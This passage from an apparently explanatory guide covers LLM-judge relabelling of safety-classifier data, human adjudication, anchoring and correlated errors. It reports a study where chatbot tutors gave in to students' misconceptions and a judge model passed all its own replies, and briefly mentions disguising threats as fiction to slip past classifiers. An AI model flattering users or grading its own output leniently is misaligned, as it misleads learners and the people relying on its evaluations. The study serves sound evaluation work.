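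In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, by contrast, the judge, GPT-5-mini, was stricter than the human labellers. It found 92% of the texts they had labelled hateful, but 18% of the texts it called hateful had a non-hateful human label. Its F1 score was 86.5, almost the same as the 86.4 that TweetHate, a much older and smaller hate speech classifier, scored on the same texts in the original study. A stronger language model does not necessarily match a particular set of human labels better than a small classifier built for the task.

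The judge's agreement with people also varied with the group a text was about. Its F1 was 95.9 for texts about Christians and 95.5 for those about Mormons, but 75.4 for texts about Asian people and 76.1 for those about Black people. A team that adopted all the judge's labels would change many more human labels for some groups than for others, and a classifier could learn that difference. Nobody adjudicated the disputes, so the low scores could reflect errors by the judge, the human labelers, or both.

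### When the judge also labels the test set

Relabelling the test set along with the training data makes it hard to tell whether the new labels are any better. Avinash and colleagues appear to have done this. They report relabelling 48,218 text examples, which is exactly the sum of their 39,691 training and 8,527 test examples. They also report relabelling 17,004 images, which equals their training and test images combined. They left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of their classifier comparison because it had been the judge, but they scored the other models on the relabelled test set.

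If the judge changed test labels at the same rate as the rest, it changed about 1,800 of the 8,527 text labels in the test set. A classifier trained on the judge's labels then gets credit for repeating the judge's mistakes, and a competing classifier loses points for avoiding them. Suppose the judge wrongly labels all threats in fiction as safe, including real threats that a user has disguised as a story. Avinash and colleagues' classifier, Protect, would learn to pass these messages, and each one it passed would count as a correct answer.

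The reported accuracies show why this matters:

| Text test | Protect | GPT-4.1 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 97.5% | 97.4% | 94.0% |
| Sexism | 95.0% | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| Privacy | 85.7% | 85.1% | 73.3% |
| Prompt injection | 97.2% | 85.5% | 88.5% |

Protect leads GPT-4.1 by less than three points in three of the four tests, a small margin compared with the share of labels that the judge probably changed. The lead is large for prompt injection (attempts to override a chatbot's instructions), but Protect had also trained on other examples from the same sources, which would help it regardless of who supplied the labels. The scores show that Protect learned to reproduce the judge's labels well, but not how often those labels follow the policy.

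The HateBench study contains a similar warning. TweetHate narrowly beat OpenAI's moderation model on the older texts, which people had labelled, with an F1 of 84.4 against 83.8. But OpenAI's model came first on every measure on the new texts, which GPT-5-mini had labelled. The researchers think this is probably because the judge and the moderation model both come from OpenAI. The texts also differed, so the change of judge may not fully explain the result.

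Correcting only the disputed labels in a test set also favours the judge, even if people make the corrections. Measured against the original labels, the judge is wrong on every disputed example, so each correction in its favour raises its score. Its score can't fall, because the labels it agreed with stay as they are. In Nahum and colleagues' study, GPT-4's ROC AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93 after the corrections, while a small model trained on the original labels fell from second to eighth of nine. Much of that change is probably genuine, since the experts correcting the labels didn't know which label was the judge's. But the researchers didn't look for errors that GPT-4 shared with the original labels, and correcting any would have lowered its score.

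Using someone else's test set avoids the problem only if its labels are independent of the judge. Ghosh and colleagues chose their jury by comparing candidate models' labels with those of WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, on 2,000 examples. They then tested their classifier on two sets of responses that closely resemble WildGuard's training data. When they trained on WildGuard's labels instead of the jury's, the score on XSTest rose to 92.6, higher than that of any version trained with the jury. High scores on these test sets may partly reflect similarity to WildGuard.

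A gold set that people label without the judge's help gives a clearer answer and need not be large. For the HateBench study, researchers labelled 900 of the new texts by hand, 100 from each of the nine language models that wrote them. GPT-5-mini matched the human label on 87.6% of these texts. It matched on every text from the two newest OpenAI models, but neither model had produced any hate speech in the full collection. It differed on 36 of the 100 texts from OPT, an older Meta model, mostly by labelling harmless texts as hateful.

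## Sending disputed examples to people

A team that sends disputed examples to people needs a rule for choosing the examples and a procedure for the adjudicator to follow. A poor rule wastes the adjudicator's time on labels that were already right. If the procedure is poor, the adjudicator may repeat the judge's label, and the team then pays people for labels the judge could have produced almost for free.

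### What can trigger routing

| Trigger | Examples it selects | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The judge and the original label differ | Those where one of the two is wrong | Errors that both share |
| Two or more models differ | Those that at least one model gets wrong | Errors that all the models share |
| The judge's confidence is low | Those the judge finds hard, disputed or not | The judge's confident errors |
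| A trained router predicts that a person will help | Those that resemble past failures | Failures unlike any in the router's training data |

Comparing the judge's label with the original can catch mistakes that the other triggers miss. Suppose a word list labelled the crime story unsafe and every model confidently calls it safe. The models agree and none is unsure, so only the comparison with the original label flags the story. This trigger also selects many examples that hardly need human review. In an audit of hallucination labels by Li and colleagues, the cheap judge, JEV, and GPT-6 both contradicted the dataset on 26 answers. A human adjudicator found that the evidence did not support the dataset's label for 24 of them.

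Comparing models works even when the data has no labels yet. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used this method to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models from different companies read each page. If they gave the same text for a field, such as a doctor's address, the system accepted it. Otherwise, a person decided. A second pair of models and a second person repeated the work, and a final reviewer settled any differences between the two results. On a test page of 380 fields, single models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of words wrong. The two versions corrected by people had error rates of 3.0% and 0.8%, and the final version had 0.3%.

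Yi argues for accepting fields on which two models agree, because independent models with word error rates of 8.7% and 4.4% would both be wrong at most 0.4% of the time and would rarely make the same mistake. The claim about rarely making the same mistake doesn't carry over to safety labels. A misread address can take many forms, but when the only labels are safe and unsafe, two models that are both wrong always agree. Even in the directories, faint or broken print led models from different companies to make the same mistakes, which caused both errors left on the test page.

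Sending examples to a person whenever the judge has low confidence can also catch cases where the judge agrees with the original label but is unsure. However, it misses the judge's confident errors. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether 200 general chatbot answers contained hallucinations, without giving them a reference text. The judges matched the human labels on only 54% to 56% of the answers, though their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. The confidence of one of the judges, JEV, was unrelated to whether its verdicts were right, so no confidence threshold would have picked out the answers that needed a person.

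Teams can combine triggers for human review and add others, such as a change in the judge's label when the same policy is worded differently.

### Predicting where people help

A trained router learns from past results which examples benefit from a human label. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced HyPER, a router of this kind for preference data. Each example in preference data is a prompt with two chatbot answers and a label marking the better one. Developers use this data to train a reward model, which scores answers by quality.

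The researchers first built a dataset called MultiPref, with more than 10,000 examples that both people and GPT-4 had labelled. Each example could therefore carry either label, and the researchers could assemble many versions of the dataset with different mixtures. Miranda (2024) describes the next steps in *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post about the method:

1. For each mixture, count how many human-labelled examples have certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar answers.
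2. Train a reward model on the mixture and record its score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.
3. Fit a quadratic regression that predicts the score from the counts.
4. Simulate many new mixtures, predict a score for each without training anything, and choose the mixture with the highest prediction.

The chosen mixtures beat both all-human and all-model labels by 7–13% on RewardBench. For MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat the all-human labels. Those gains may come partly from fitting the benchmark, because the router had learned to predict RewardBench scores. On other benchmarks, where the reward model had to pick the best of several answers, the mixtures won by only 2–3%.

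Miranda and colleagues found that human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. They suggest that people add little on simple examples and may find the most complex ones at least as hard as a model does. If this holds for safety classifiers, stories like the one about the debt collector are a better use of an adjudicator's time than plain threats or harmless small talk.

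HyPER selects examples where a human label would improve the trained model, not examples whose labels are wrong, since there is no written policy that would make a preference label wrong. A safety team could use the same approach by training classifiers on different mixtures of human and model labels and scoring them on a gold set, but people would have to label a large set of examples before the router could save any work.

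A router can also predict failure one example at a time. In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for Wayfair, an online retailer that must check whether product photos meet 11 rules for a listing's main image. Two versions of the same model can check each photo, one with extended reasoning and one without. The router estimates the probability that each version will be right and the probability that both will fail, and sends the photo to a person if both versions seem unreliable.

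The router sent 21.7% of 1,405 test photos to people, and the system scored 82.8%, compared with 69.3% for the reasoning version alone. But Lyu and colleagues treated every human decision as correct. Under that rule, sending the same share of photos at random would have given a score of about 76%, so roughly half the gain came from the router's choice of photos. If people got 20% of the routed photos wrong, the system's score would fall to about 78%.

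A much simpler rule did almost as well. It sent a photo to a person when both versions of the model reported confidence below a threshold. It scored 82.0% and sent 20.0% of the photos to people. The trained router's clearest advantage was that it used the expensive reasoning version less often. With either method, more than 17% of the photos had a wrong verdict that no person had reviewed. A safety team should therefore try a confidence threshold first, and train a router only if the threshold misses errors that the router can find.

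### A stronger model before a person

A stronger model can settle some disputes that seem to need a person. In Li and colleagues' system, JEV passes uncertain cases to GPT-6, which doesn't see JEV's verdict and so can't simply repeat it.

How often JEV sends comparisons to the stronger model depends on the task. With the same threshold of 0.9, it sent 25% of the comparisons from RewardBench and 65% of those from JudgeBench, a harder benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. In a live run on 570 comparisons from two new sets, with thresholds chosen on 100 labelled examples from each, it sent 74% and matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%.

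No person takes part in this system, but a member of Li and colleagues' team audited it. From a sample of 990 examples, this adjudicator judged every one on which either model contradicted the dataset, without seeing the dataset's labels or the models' verdicts. On JudgeBench, the two models gave different verdicts on 69 of these examples. The adjudicator sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, and reached no clear decision on 11, so sending those disputes to people instead of GPT-6 would have gained almost nothing. A person had more to add on RewardBench, where the verdict more often depends on taste. The adjudicator sided with GPT-6 on 17 of the 29 disputes there and with JEV on five, and reached no clear decision on seven.

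A stronger model seems to help less with safety examples than with tasks where the judge has to work something out. On tasks of that kind, in expert knowledge, code, maths and logic puzzles, GPT-6 beat JEV by 7 to 28 points. On comparisons that tested whether a chatbot should refuse a harmful request, JEV scored 96.5% and GPT-6 94.5%. On requests that a chatbot should answer, they scored 88.3% and 89.9%. GPT-6 is much more expensive but was no better overall at these safety judgements, so a safety team can't assume that a stronger model will settle its disputes correctly. The team should check a sample of the model's decisions before adding it as a step between the judge and the adjudicator.

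A second model also can't correct an error it shares with the first. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 comparisons that JEV got wrong, but made the same mistake on the other 15.

### A guarantee on the error rate

HyPAC, which Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *HyPAC*, puts a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a person into one system, and sets the thresholds so that the share of wrong labels stays below a limit. Each example x gets an uncertainty score U(x) between 0 and 1. In the main version, this is one minus the average probability that a model gave to the tokens in its answer. Two thresholds, u₁ and u₂, then determine who labels the example:

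- the fast model, if U(x) ≤ u₁
- the reasoning model, if u₁ < U(x) ≤ u₂
- a person, if U(x) > u₂

Raising either threshold makes labelling cheaper and lets more errors through. The team wants the cheapest pair of thresholds that keeps the error rate R at or below a tolerance ε, but it can't measure R without correct labels for everything. It therefore takes a calibration set of m examples, has people label them, and calculates the error rate R̂ that each pair of thresholds would have produced. Since R̂ could be low by luck, the team adds a safety margin:

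upper bound = R̂ + z × s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors, and z is 1.645 if the team accepts a 5% risk of failure. HyPAC keeps only the pairs whose upper bound is at most ε, and picks the cheapest of them. (People can also label just a random part of the calibration set, in which case the method gives their labels more weight.)

Suppose the tolerance is 5% and a pair of thresholds gives an error rate of 3.5% on the calibration set. With 1,000 examples, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.5%, so the pair qualifies. With 200 examples, it is about 5.6%, so the team has to choose lower thresholds, which send more examples to people.

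Zeng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of calibration set, the true error rate stays within the tolerance:

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and safety data strains most of them.

The most serious assumption is that human labels are always correct. If people decide 20% of the examples and get a fifth of those wrong, they add four percentage points of error that the method's guarantee doesn't include. A dataset with a guaranteed error rate of 5% could then have an error rate of 9%, even if the calibration labels were perfect.

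The calibration examples must also come from the same source as the rest. If users find a new way to disguise threats after the team has set its thresholds, the guarantee no longer applies. The proof assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty. Lyu and colleagues' results give some reason to check this, since on about 10% of the photos the version of their model without reasoning was right and the reasoning version was wrong.

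Finally, the limit counts missed harms and false alarms equally. With 10,000 examples, a 5% limit allows 500 errors, and all of them could be missed harms. Because HyPAC can work with other measures of loss, a team could count a missed harm as several errors.

Zeng and colleagues tested HyPAC on maths, logic, coding and general knowledge questions, with ε and α both set to 5%. In their best-known result, on a set of maths problems called MATH-500, HyPAC cut the cost of labelling by 78.51% compared with having people label everything. The error rate averaged 4.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs, so some runs probably ended above 5% on their small test sets.

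The researchers measured the saving in that result in tokens, not money, and counted each human label as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer they allowed a model to write. The saving therefore means mainly that people labelled at most about 21% of the problems. It also leaves out the human labels in the calibration set. On the general knowledge questions, the full system saved 49.4%, and a system with only the fast model and people saved 49.0%. Adding a reasoning model helped more on MATH-500, where the system without it saved 70.9%.

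### What the adjudicator sees

An adjudicator who has seen the judge's label may lean towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), in which 410 crowd workers labelled quotations from community conversations. In the main part, five people read each of 200 quotations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some workers saw only the quotation. Others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that named an AI as the source, or as highlighted answers in the form.

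Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of GPT-4's labels by majority vote, while those who saw its suggestions chose 81% to 87%, whether or not the interface mentioned an AI. With suggestions, the number of quotations labeled "Basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. Workers who saw suggestions said they felt more confident, but they took 66 to 79 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 for those who didn't, partly because the researchers also asked them to rate the suggestions.

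The experiment shows that labels from people who have seen a model's answer are not independent of the model. It doesn't show that GPT-4's suggestions made the labels worse. Nobody established the correct labels, and the workers often disagreed with each other when they worked unaided, so the suggestions may have helped in some cases. Schroeder and colleagues also didn't test experts, who might be more likely to keep their own reading.

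The benefit of routing disputes to people depends on how independently they decide from the judge's label. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 examples, an adjudicator who was wrong in 15% of the disputes left 260 errors. If the same adjudicator accepts the judge's label in half of the disputes, about 380 errors remain. If the adjudicator always accepts it, 500 remain, the same as with judge relabelling.

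Anchoring would also bias a gold set. Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 labels against two sets of human labels. GPT-4's F1 was 47 against labels from unaided workers and 79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. A team that makes a gold set by having people correct the judge's labels may therefore greatly overestimate how good the judge is.

The simplest protection is to show the adjudicator only the message and the policy. Another is to show both conflicting labels without saying where they came from. *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) did this with claims from messages on a white supremacist forum. One expert labelled each of the 1,615 claims as an important factual statement that needed checking, an unimportant factual statement, or not a factual statement. The model OLMo2-32B labelled each claim three times. If the model's majority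 label differed from the expert's, or its three labels all differed, a second expert decided. This adjudicator saw the two labels in random order and could choose a different one.

The adjudicator received 754 claims, or 47% of the total. The decision matched the first expert's label in 78% of them, the model's in 18%, and neither in the rest. Adopting the model's label in every dispute would have badly damaged the dataset. This is partly because OLMo2-32B is a fairly small open model and agreed with the first expert on fewer than 60% of the claims. Ocampo and colleagues didn't compare their blind adjudicator with one who knew where each label came from, so it's unclear how much of the result was due to blinding. The two experts may also have interpreted the guidelines in the same way, while the model did not.

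The researchers checked the final labels against a version made entirely by people, in which three experts labelled every claim and a fourth settled three-way splits. Kappa between the two versions was 0.80, which is somewhat inflated because both used the first expert's labels. The version with the model needed 2,369 human decisions, compared with 4,918 for the fully human one.

Yi argues that showing two conflicting answers reduces anchoring, because the adjudicator has no single suggestion to accept, but Yi didn't test this. In one case from the directories, though, one model read a name as "Taitbout" and another as "Taihout". The human adjudicator chose "Taitbout", but the reference transcription has "Taibout". Poor print may explain the mistake, but showing two wrong answers can also make the correct one easier to overlook.

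This danger is smaller when the only labels are safe and unsafe. If the sources are hidden, telling an adjudicator that one source called the crime story safe and another called it unsafe reveals only that the story is disputed. A team can hide this too by mixing in some agreed examples, which also lets the team check labels that nobody disputed. When labels also name the kind of harm, showing two of them narrows the choice, so it is safer to show none.

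### How many adjudicators, and what they record

A single adjudicator makes careless mistakes. In Yi's project, one person accidentally left every field blank for one doctor, including fields that the models had partly read correctly. More often, experts read an example differently. When Ocampo and colleagues had three experts label every claim, two outvoted the third on 43% of them. Each expert was therefore in the minority on about 14% of claims on average, and the rate is probably higher on disputed claims.

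If adjudicators err independently and each is wrong with probability h, the majority of three is wrong with probability

3h²(1 − h) + h³

At h = 15% the formula gives about 6%, which would cut the 260 errors in the illustration to about 135. At h = 40% it still gives 35%, so extra votes help little when adjudicators are often wrong. The real gain will usually be smaller, because a message that misleads one adjudicator tends to mislead others.

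A team can get the same result as a majority vote of three by having two adjudicators decide separately and asking a third only when they differ. At h = 15%, the first two differ on about a quarter of the examples, so the team needs an average of about 2.3 decisions per example.

It also helps to record which rule in the policy decided the case. Wayfair's reviewers checked each photo against all 11 rules, so Lyu and colleagues could see which rules people and models applied differently. For the crime story, "safe, because the threat is part of a fictional scene" is more useful than "safe" alone. Another adjudicator can check the reason against the policy, and the team can look for other stories where it applies.

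If adjudicators also read the judge's reasoning, it matters whether they do so before or after deciding. They can decide and write down a reason first, then read the judge's argument and change their answer if it convinces them. If the team keeps both answers, it can measure how often the judge's argument changes people's answers and, on examples with known labels, whether those changes make the answers more accurate.

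### Adjudicators who ask a language model

Hiding the judge's label doesn't help if the adjudicator secretly pastes the message into a chatbot. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers produced with language models. They also cite two figures for how many workers do this. A 2023 estimate was that 30–40% of crowd workers used models to produce text, and in a later study 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

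These figures are for writing tasks. Choosing "safe" or "unsafe" takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so fewer people may ask a model to do it. Those who do are harder to catch, because the researchers in the survey mostly noticed a typical AI writing style or suspiciously fast work, and a label has no writing style. Asking adjudicators for written reasons gives the team something to inspect, though adjudicators can use a chatbot to write those too.

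*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether an annotator's labels agree with colleagues' labels more than the model's labels alone would explain. Suppose a popular model labels a set of messages safe, and two careful annotators each call 20% of them unsafe, mostly the same ones. They might agree on 92% of the messages. But one annotator's label for one message would match the other's label for a different message only 68% of the time. The score is the difference, 24 points, which reflects what both people noticed and the model missed. An annotator who copies the model calls all of these messages safe. That matches a careful colleague's label 80% of the time, whether the two labels are for the same message or different ones, so the copier scores zero.

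The test needs several people to label the same examples, and the team has to guess roughly which model people are copying from. Zhang and colleagues evaluated it on real human labels but simulated the cheating. The test can detect people who copy the model on all or some of their examples, but it is much less reliable against people who form their own opinion and then adjust it after asking a model.

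Copying is particularly harmful in routing if the adjudicator asks the same model that was the judge. The adjudicator will confirm the judge's label in nearly every dispute, and the team may take this as proof that the judge is excellent and stop routing altogether. One precaution is to include examples that the judge is known to get wrong. Someone who copies the judge will get almost all of these wrong, while a careful adjudicator will get many of them right.

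## Errors that no dispute reveals

Even a perfect adjudicator cannot correct an error that both sources make, because the sources agree on that example and the adjudicator never sees it. The earlier illustration had only 50 such errors in 10,000 examples because it assumed that the two sources err independently.

### When both sources fail together

Keep the error rates at 10% for the original labels and 5% for the judge, but suppose that both are wrong on 300 examples instead of 50:

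| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original label right | 8,800 | 200 |
| Original label wrong | 700 | 300 |

Disputes fall from 1,400 to 900, and the share settled in the judge's favor rises from 68% to 78%. Neither source is more accurate than before, although these changes make the data look cleaner and the judge look better.

Judge relabelling still leaves 500 errors. Routing with h = 15% leaves 135 + 300 = 435, compared with 260 when the errors were independent, and even a perfect adjudicator leaves 300. If s is the share of examples on which both sources are wrong, the disputed share and the break-even point become

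D = e + j − 2s

h* = (j − s) / D

The break-even error rate falls from 32% to about 22%. An adjudicator who is wrong in a quarter of disputes would previously have improved on the judge (400 errors against 500), but now does slightly worse (525).

Shared errors also make the earlier method of estimating e from the disputed share unreliable. With D = 9% and j = 5%, the formula (D − j) / (1 − 2j) gives an e of 4.4%, less than half the true 10%. The team would conclude that its labels were slightly better than the judge's and keep them, even though relabelling would have halved the errors.

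### Discrepant analysis in medical testing

Medical laboratories ran into this problem when they evaluated DNA-amplification tests for infections such as chlamydia. They had no perfect test for comparison, so they used an imperfect older method. In a procedure called discrepant analysis, they used a third test to settle conflicts between the two results and assumed that matching results were correct. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, pointed out that this procedure overestimates both sensitivity (the share of infected people the new test detects) and specificity (the share of uninfected people it clears), even if the third test is perfect.

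The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, gives a worked example with 220 people. It appears in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007):

| New test | Older test | People | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
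| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The third test rechecks the nine people with conflicting results and agrees with the new test in eight cases. If the laboratory corrects the older test's results to match, agreement with the new test rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, or 219 of 220 people. But the new test is wrong for eight people, and seven of them never had a third test because the first two tests agreed. The new test's sensitivity therefore appears to be 45 out of 46, or 98%, when it is actually 44 out of 51, or 86.3%.

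The same reasoning applies to labels. The judge corresponds to the new test, the original label to the older test, and the adjudicator to the third test. In the example with 300 shared errors, a perfect adjudicator reviews the 900 disputes and finds the judge wrong in 200 and the original label wrong in 700. A team that assumes the agreed labels are right will estimate error rates of 2% for the judge and 7% for the original labels, when the true rates are 5% and 10%. It will also believe that the finished dataset has no errors, when it has 300.

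Shared errors inflate some measures more than others. In the FDA's example, six of the seven shared errors are missed cases, so sensitivity looks almost 12 points too high and specificity less than one point. Hadgu's later paper *Discrepant analysis* rejects the claim, made by the method's defenders, that it hardly biases specificity. The paper's more fundamental objection is that a new test should play no part in deciding who has the disease. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* reports that the size of the bias also depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how many specimens are abnormal. In safety data, where unsafe messages are often the minority, the most inflated figure may be the share of unsafe messages that the judge catches.

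This objection applies to using discrepant analysis to measure quality. Reviewing disputes still repairs labels, 700 of them in the example, but it is a mistake to score the judge against the repaired dataset as if it were a gold set. The FDA accepts a second comparison test on only some people, as long as the new test's result doesn't determine which people. A safety team could likewise get a second human opinion on every example originally labelled unsafe, or on a random selection, and use the results to score the judge.

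### Do models make the same mistakes?

If an older language model produced the original labels, 300 shared errors may be more realistic than 50. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli had labels from 100 people for each of the 1,000 examples in a dataset and counted the most common label as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they err on exactly the same examples. The correlation in our example with 300 shared errors is 0.38.

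Kohli uses a formula from survey research to convert this into a number of independent votes. For k models with an average error correlation of φ, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine gave the same label on 319 examples, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models had erred independently, that error rate would have been about 0.02%. All nine were also wrong on another 22 examples, but they split between two wrong labels, so comparing their labels would have flagged those examples.

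Choosing models from different companies, as Mo and colleagues did, gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Kohli's study, the error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

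Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

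This measure can't be used when there are only two possible labels, because two models that are both wrong always give the same label. It is more useful to measure whether they are wrong on the same messages. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from error consistency, which is calculated like kappa, but from whether each model is right or wrong on an example rather than from its label. In the illustration, the error consistency between the judge and the original labels is 0 with 50 shared errors and 0.36 with 300. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to use the models' probabilities and applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. A team that upgrades both its judge and the model that supplied its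 original labels may therefore have fewer errors in total, but a larger proportion of them may never cause a dispute.

The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) suggests that the problem persists. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A person who reviewed every question on which any model dissented would have seen almost all the errors, including many that a majority vote would have missed.

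Some of this correlation may come from errors in the answer keys, because a wrong key marks every model that answers correctly as making the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. For six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. In Kohli's data, too, the most common human label may be only one of several reasonable readings.

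None of these studies measured how much a model's errors overlap with human annotators' errors. The overlap is probably smaller than that between two models, but a crowd worker and a model judge could easily both miss a threat written in unfamiliar slang.

### A study that checked the agreed labels

Few teams check labels that nobody disputes. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) checked some in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, while testing whether chatbot tutors give in to students who are wrong, which they call sycophancy. A simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pushed back, for example with "My notes say" followed by the misconception. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as tutors, and both then judged whether each tutor's second reply had corrected the student or given in.

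The judges disagreed on 530 of 4,529 usable replies. The researchers reviewed all 530 and found sycophancy in 520. They also drew 100 replies at random from those the judges agreed on. Two were unusable, and the researchers overturned the judges' verdict on 10 of the other 98. Both judges had passed all 10.

Those 98 replies are a sample of the 3,999 on which the judges agreed. If the judges missed sycophancy in 10.2% of all 3,999, as they did in the sample, they missed about 400 cases, almost as many as the researchers found by reviewing every dispute. Kasneci and Kasneci corrected the 10 cases they had found but didn't extrapolate from them, and report an overall sycophancy rate of 14.1%. Extrapolating would raise the rate to about 23%, though with so small a sample, anything from about 19% to 29% is plausible.

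The choice of judges contributed to the problem because GPT-5.2 passed every reply it had written as a tutor, so a failure in one of those replies could lead to a dispute only if Claude noticed it. The reviewers may also have been stricter than other people would be, since many replies mixed reassurance with correction and it is hard to tell kindness from giving in.

The hidden error rate can be much lower. In the GitHub study described earlier, people found wrong labels in only 0.2% of the unflagged conversations they rechecked. A team can't assume that either figure applies to its own data.

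### How many agreed examples to check

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of agreed examples, preferably without knowing that the other sources agreed. The calculation is simplest if they find no errors. If a share p of all agreed labels is wrong, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

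With 500 examples and no errors, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 0.6% of agreed labels are wrong. Finding a few errors raises the limit:

| Examples checked | No errors found | 2 errors found | 5 errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.2% | 10.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

A sample of 500 agreed examples is usually enough to tell whether 50 or 300 errors are hidden among all the agreed examples. The sample would contain about three errors on average if there were 50, and about 16 if there were 300.

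These limits apply to rates, so a large dataset can pass the check and still contain many errors. In a dataset of 1.19 million agreed examples, the size of the Qwen Team's training set, an error rate of 0.6% would mean about 7,000 wrong labels. The error rate among unsafe messages can also be much higher than the limit for the whole dataset. A team that worries most about missed harms should separately sample the examples that both sources labelled safe.

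The people checking the sample make mistakes too. If they wrongly overturn 2% of correct labels, a sample of 500 will produce about 10 false errors, more than the real errors in a sample from a clean dataset. A second person can check each overturned label, but this repeats the fault of discrepant analysis on a small scale, because nobody rechecks the errors that the first person missed. If two people separately label the whole sample, they avoid much of this problem, though they can still miss the same errors.

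Checking the sample also corrects very few labels directly. It is more useful if the errors have something in common. If several of the mislabeled examples are real threats presented as fiction, the team can search the other agreed examples for similar stories and send those to an adjudicator.

### Correcting estimates with a gold set

Sometimes a team needs an accurate figure for a whole dataset, such as the share of unsafe messages, rather than a correct label for each one. The judge can label everything cheaply, but its errors will bias the figure. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small gold set to measure the bias and subtract it:

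estimate = average judge label on all examples + average of (human label − judge label) on the gold set

In this formula, an unsafe label counts as 1 and a safe label as 0. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 messages are unsafe and the judge is wrong on 5% of each kind. It correctly labels 1,900 messages unsafe and wrongly labels another 400 unsafe, so it puts the unsafe share at 23%. In a typical random gold set of 500, people label 100 messages unsafe and the judge labels 115, a difference of 3 percentage points. Subtracting those 3 points from 23% gives the true figure of 20%.

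The gold set alone would also give an estimate of about 20%, but with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Adding the judge's labels reduces the margin to about 1.9 points, because the gold set is then used only to estimate the judge's average error, which varies less from sample to sample. Human labels alone would give the same precision only with about 1,600 labels.

The reduction in human labels is often smaller when a team uses the judge to score another model. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it scores.

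In its basic form, the method also requires a gold set drawn at random from the same messages, including ones with no dispute, because a gold set made only of disputes would measure the wrong bias. The method corrects the overall figure but doesn't show which individual labels are wrong, so the classifier would still train on the judge's errors.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

A team may also want a rule for deciding whether the judge is good enough to replace its annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that needs no gold set. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen examples. The test then has four steps:

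1. Leave out one person and compare that person's label and the model's label with those of the remaining people.
2. Calculate on what share of examples the model matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does, and the share on which the reverse is true. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the higher cost of human labels.
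4. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

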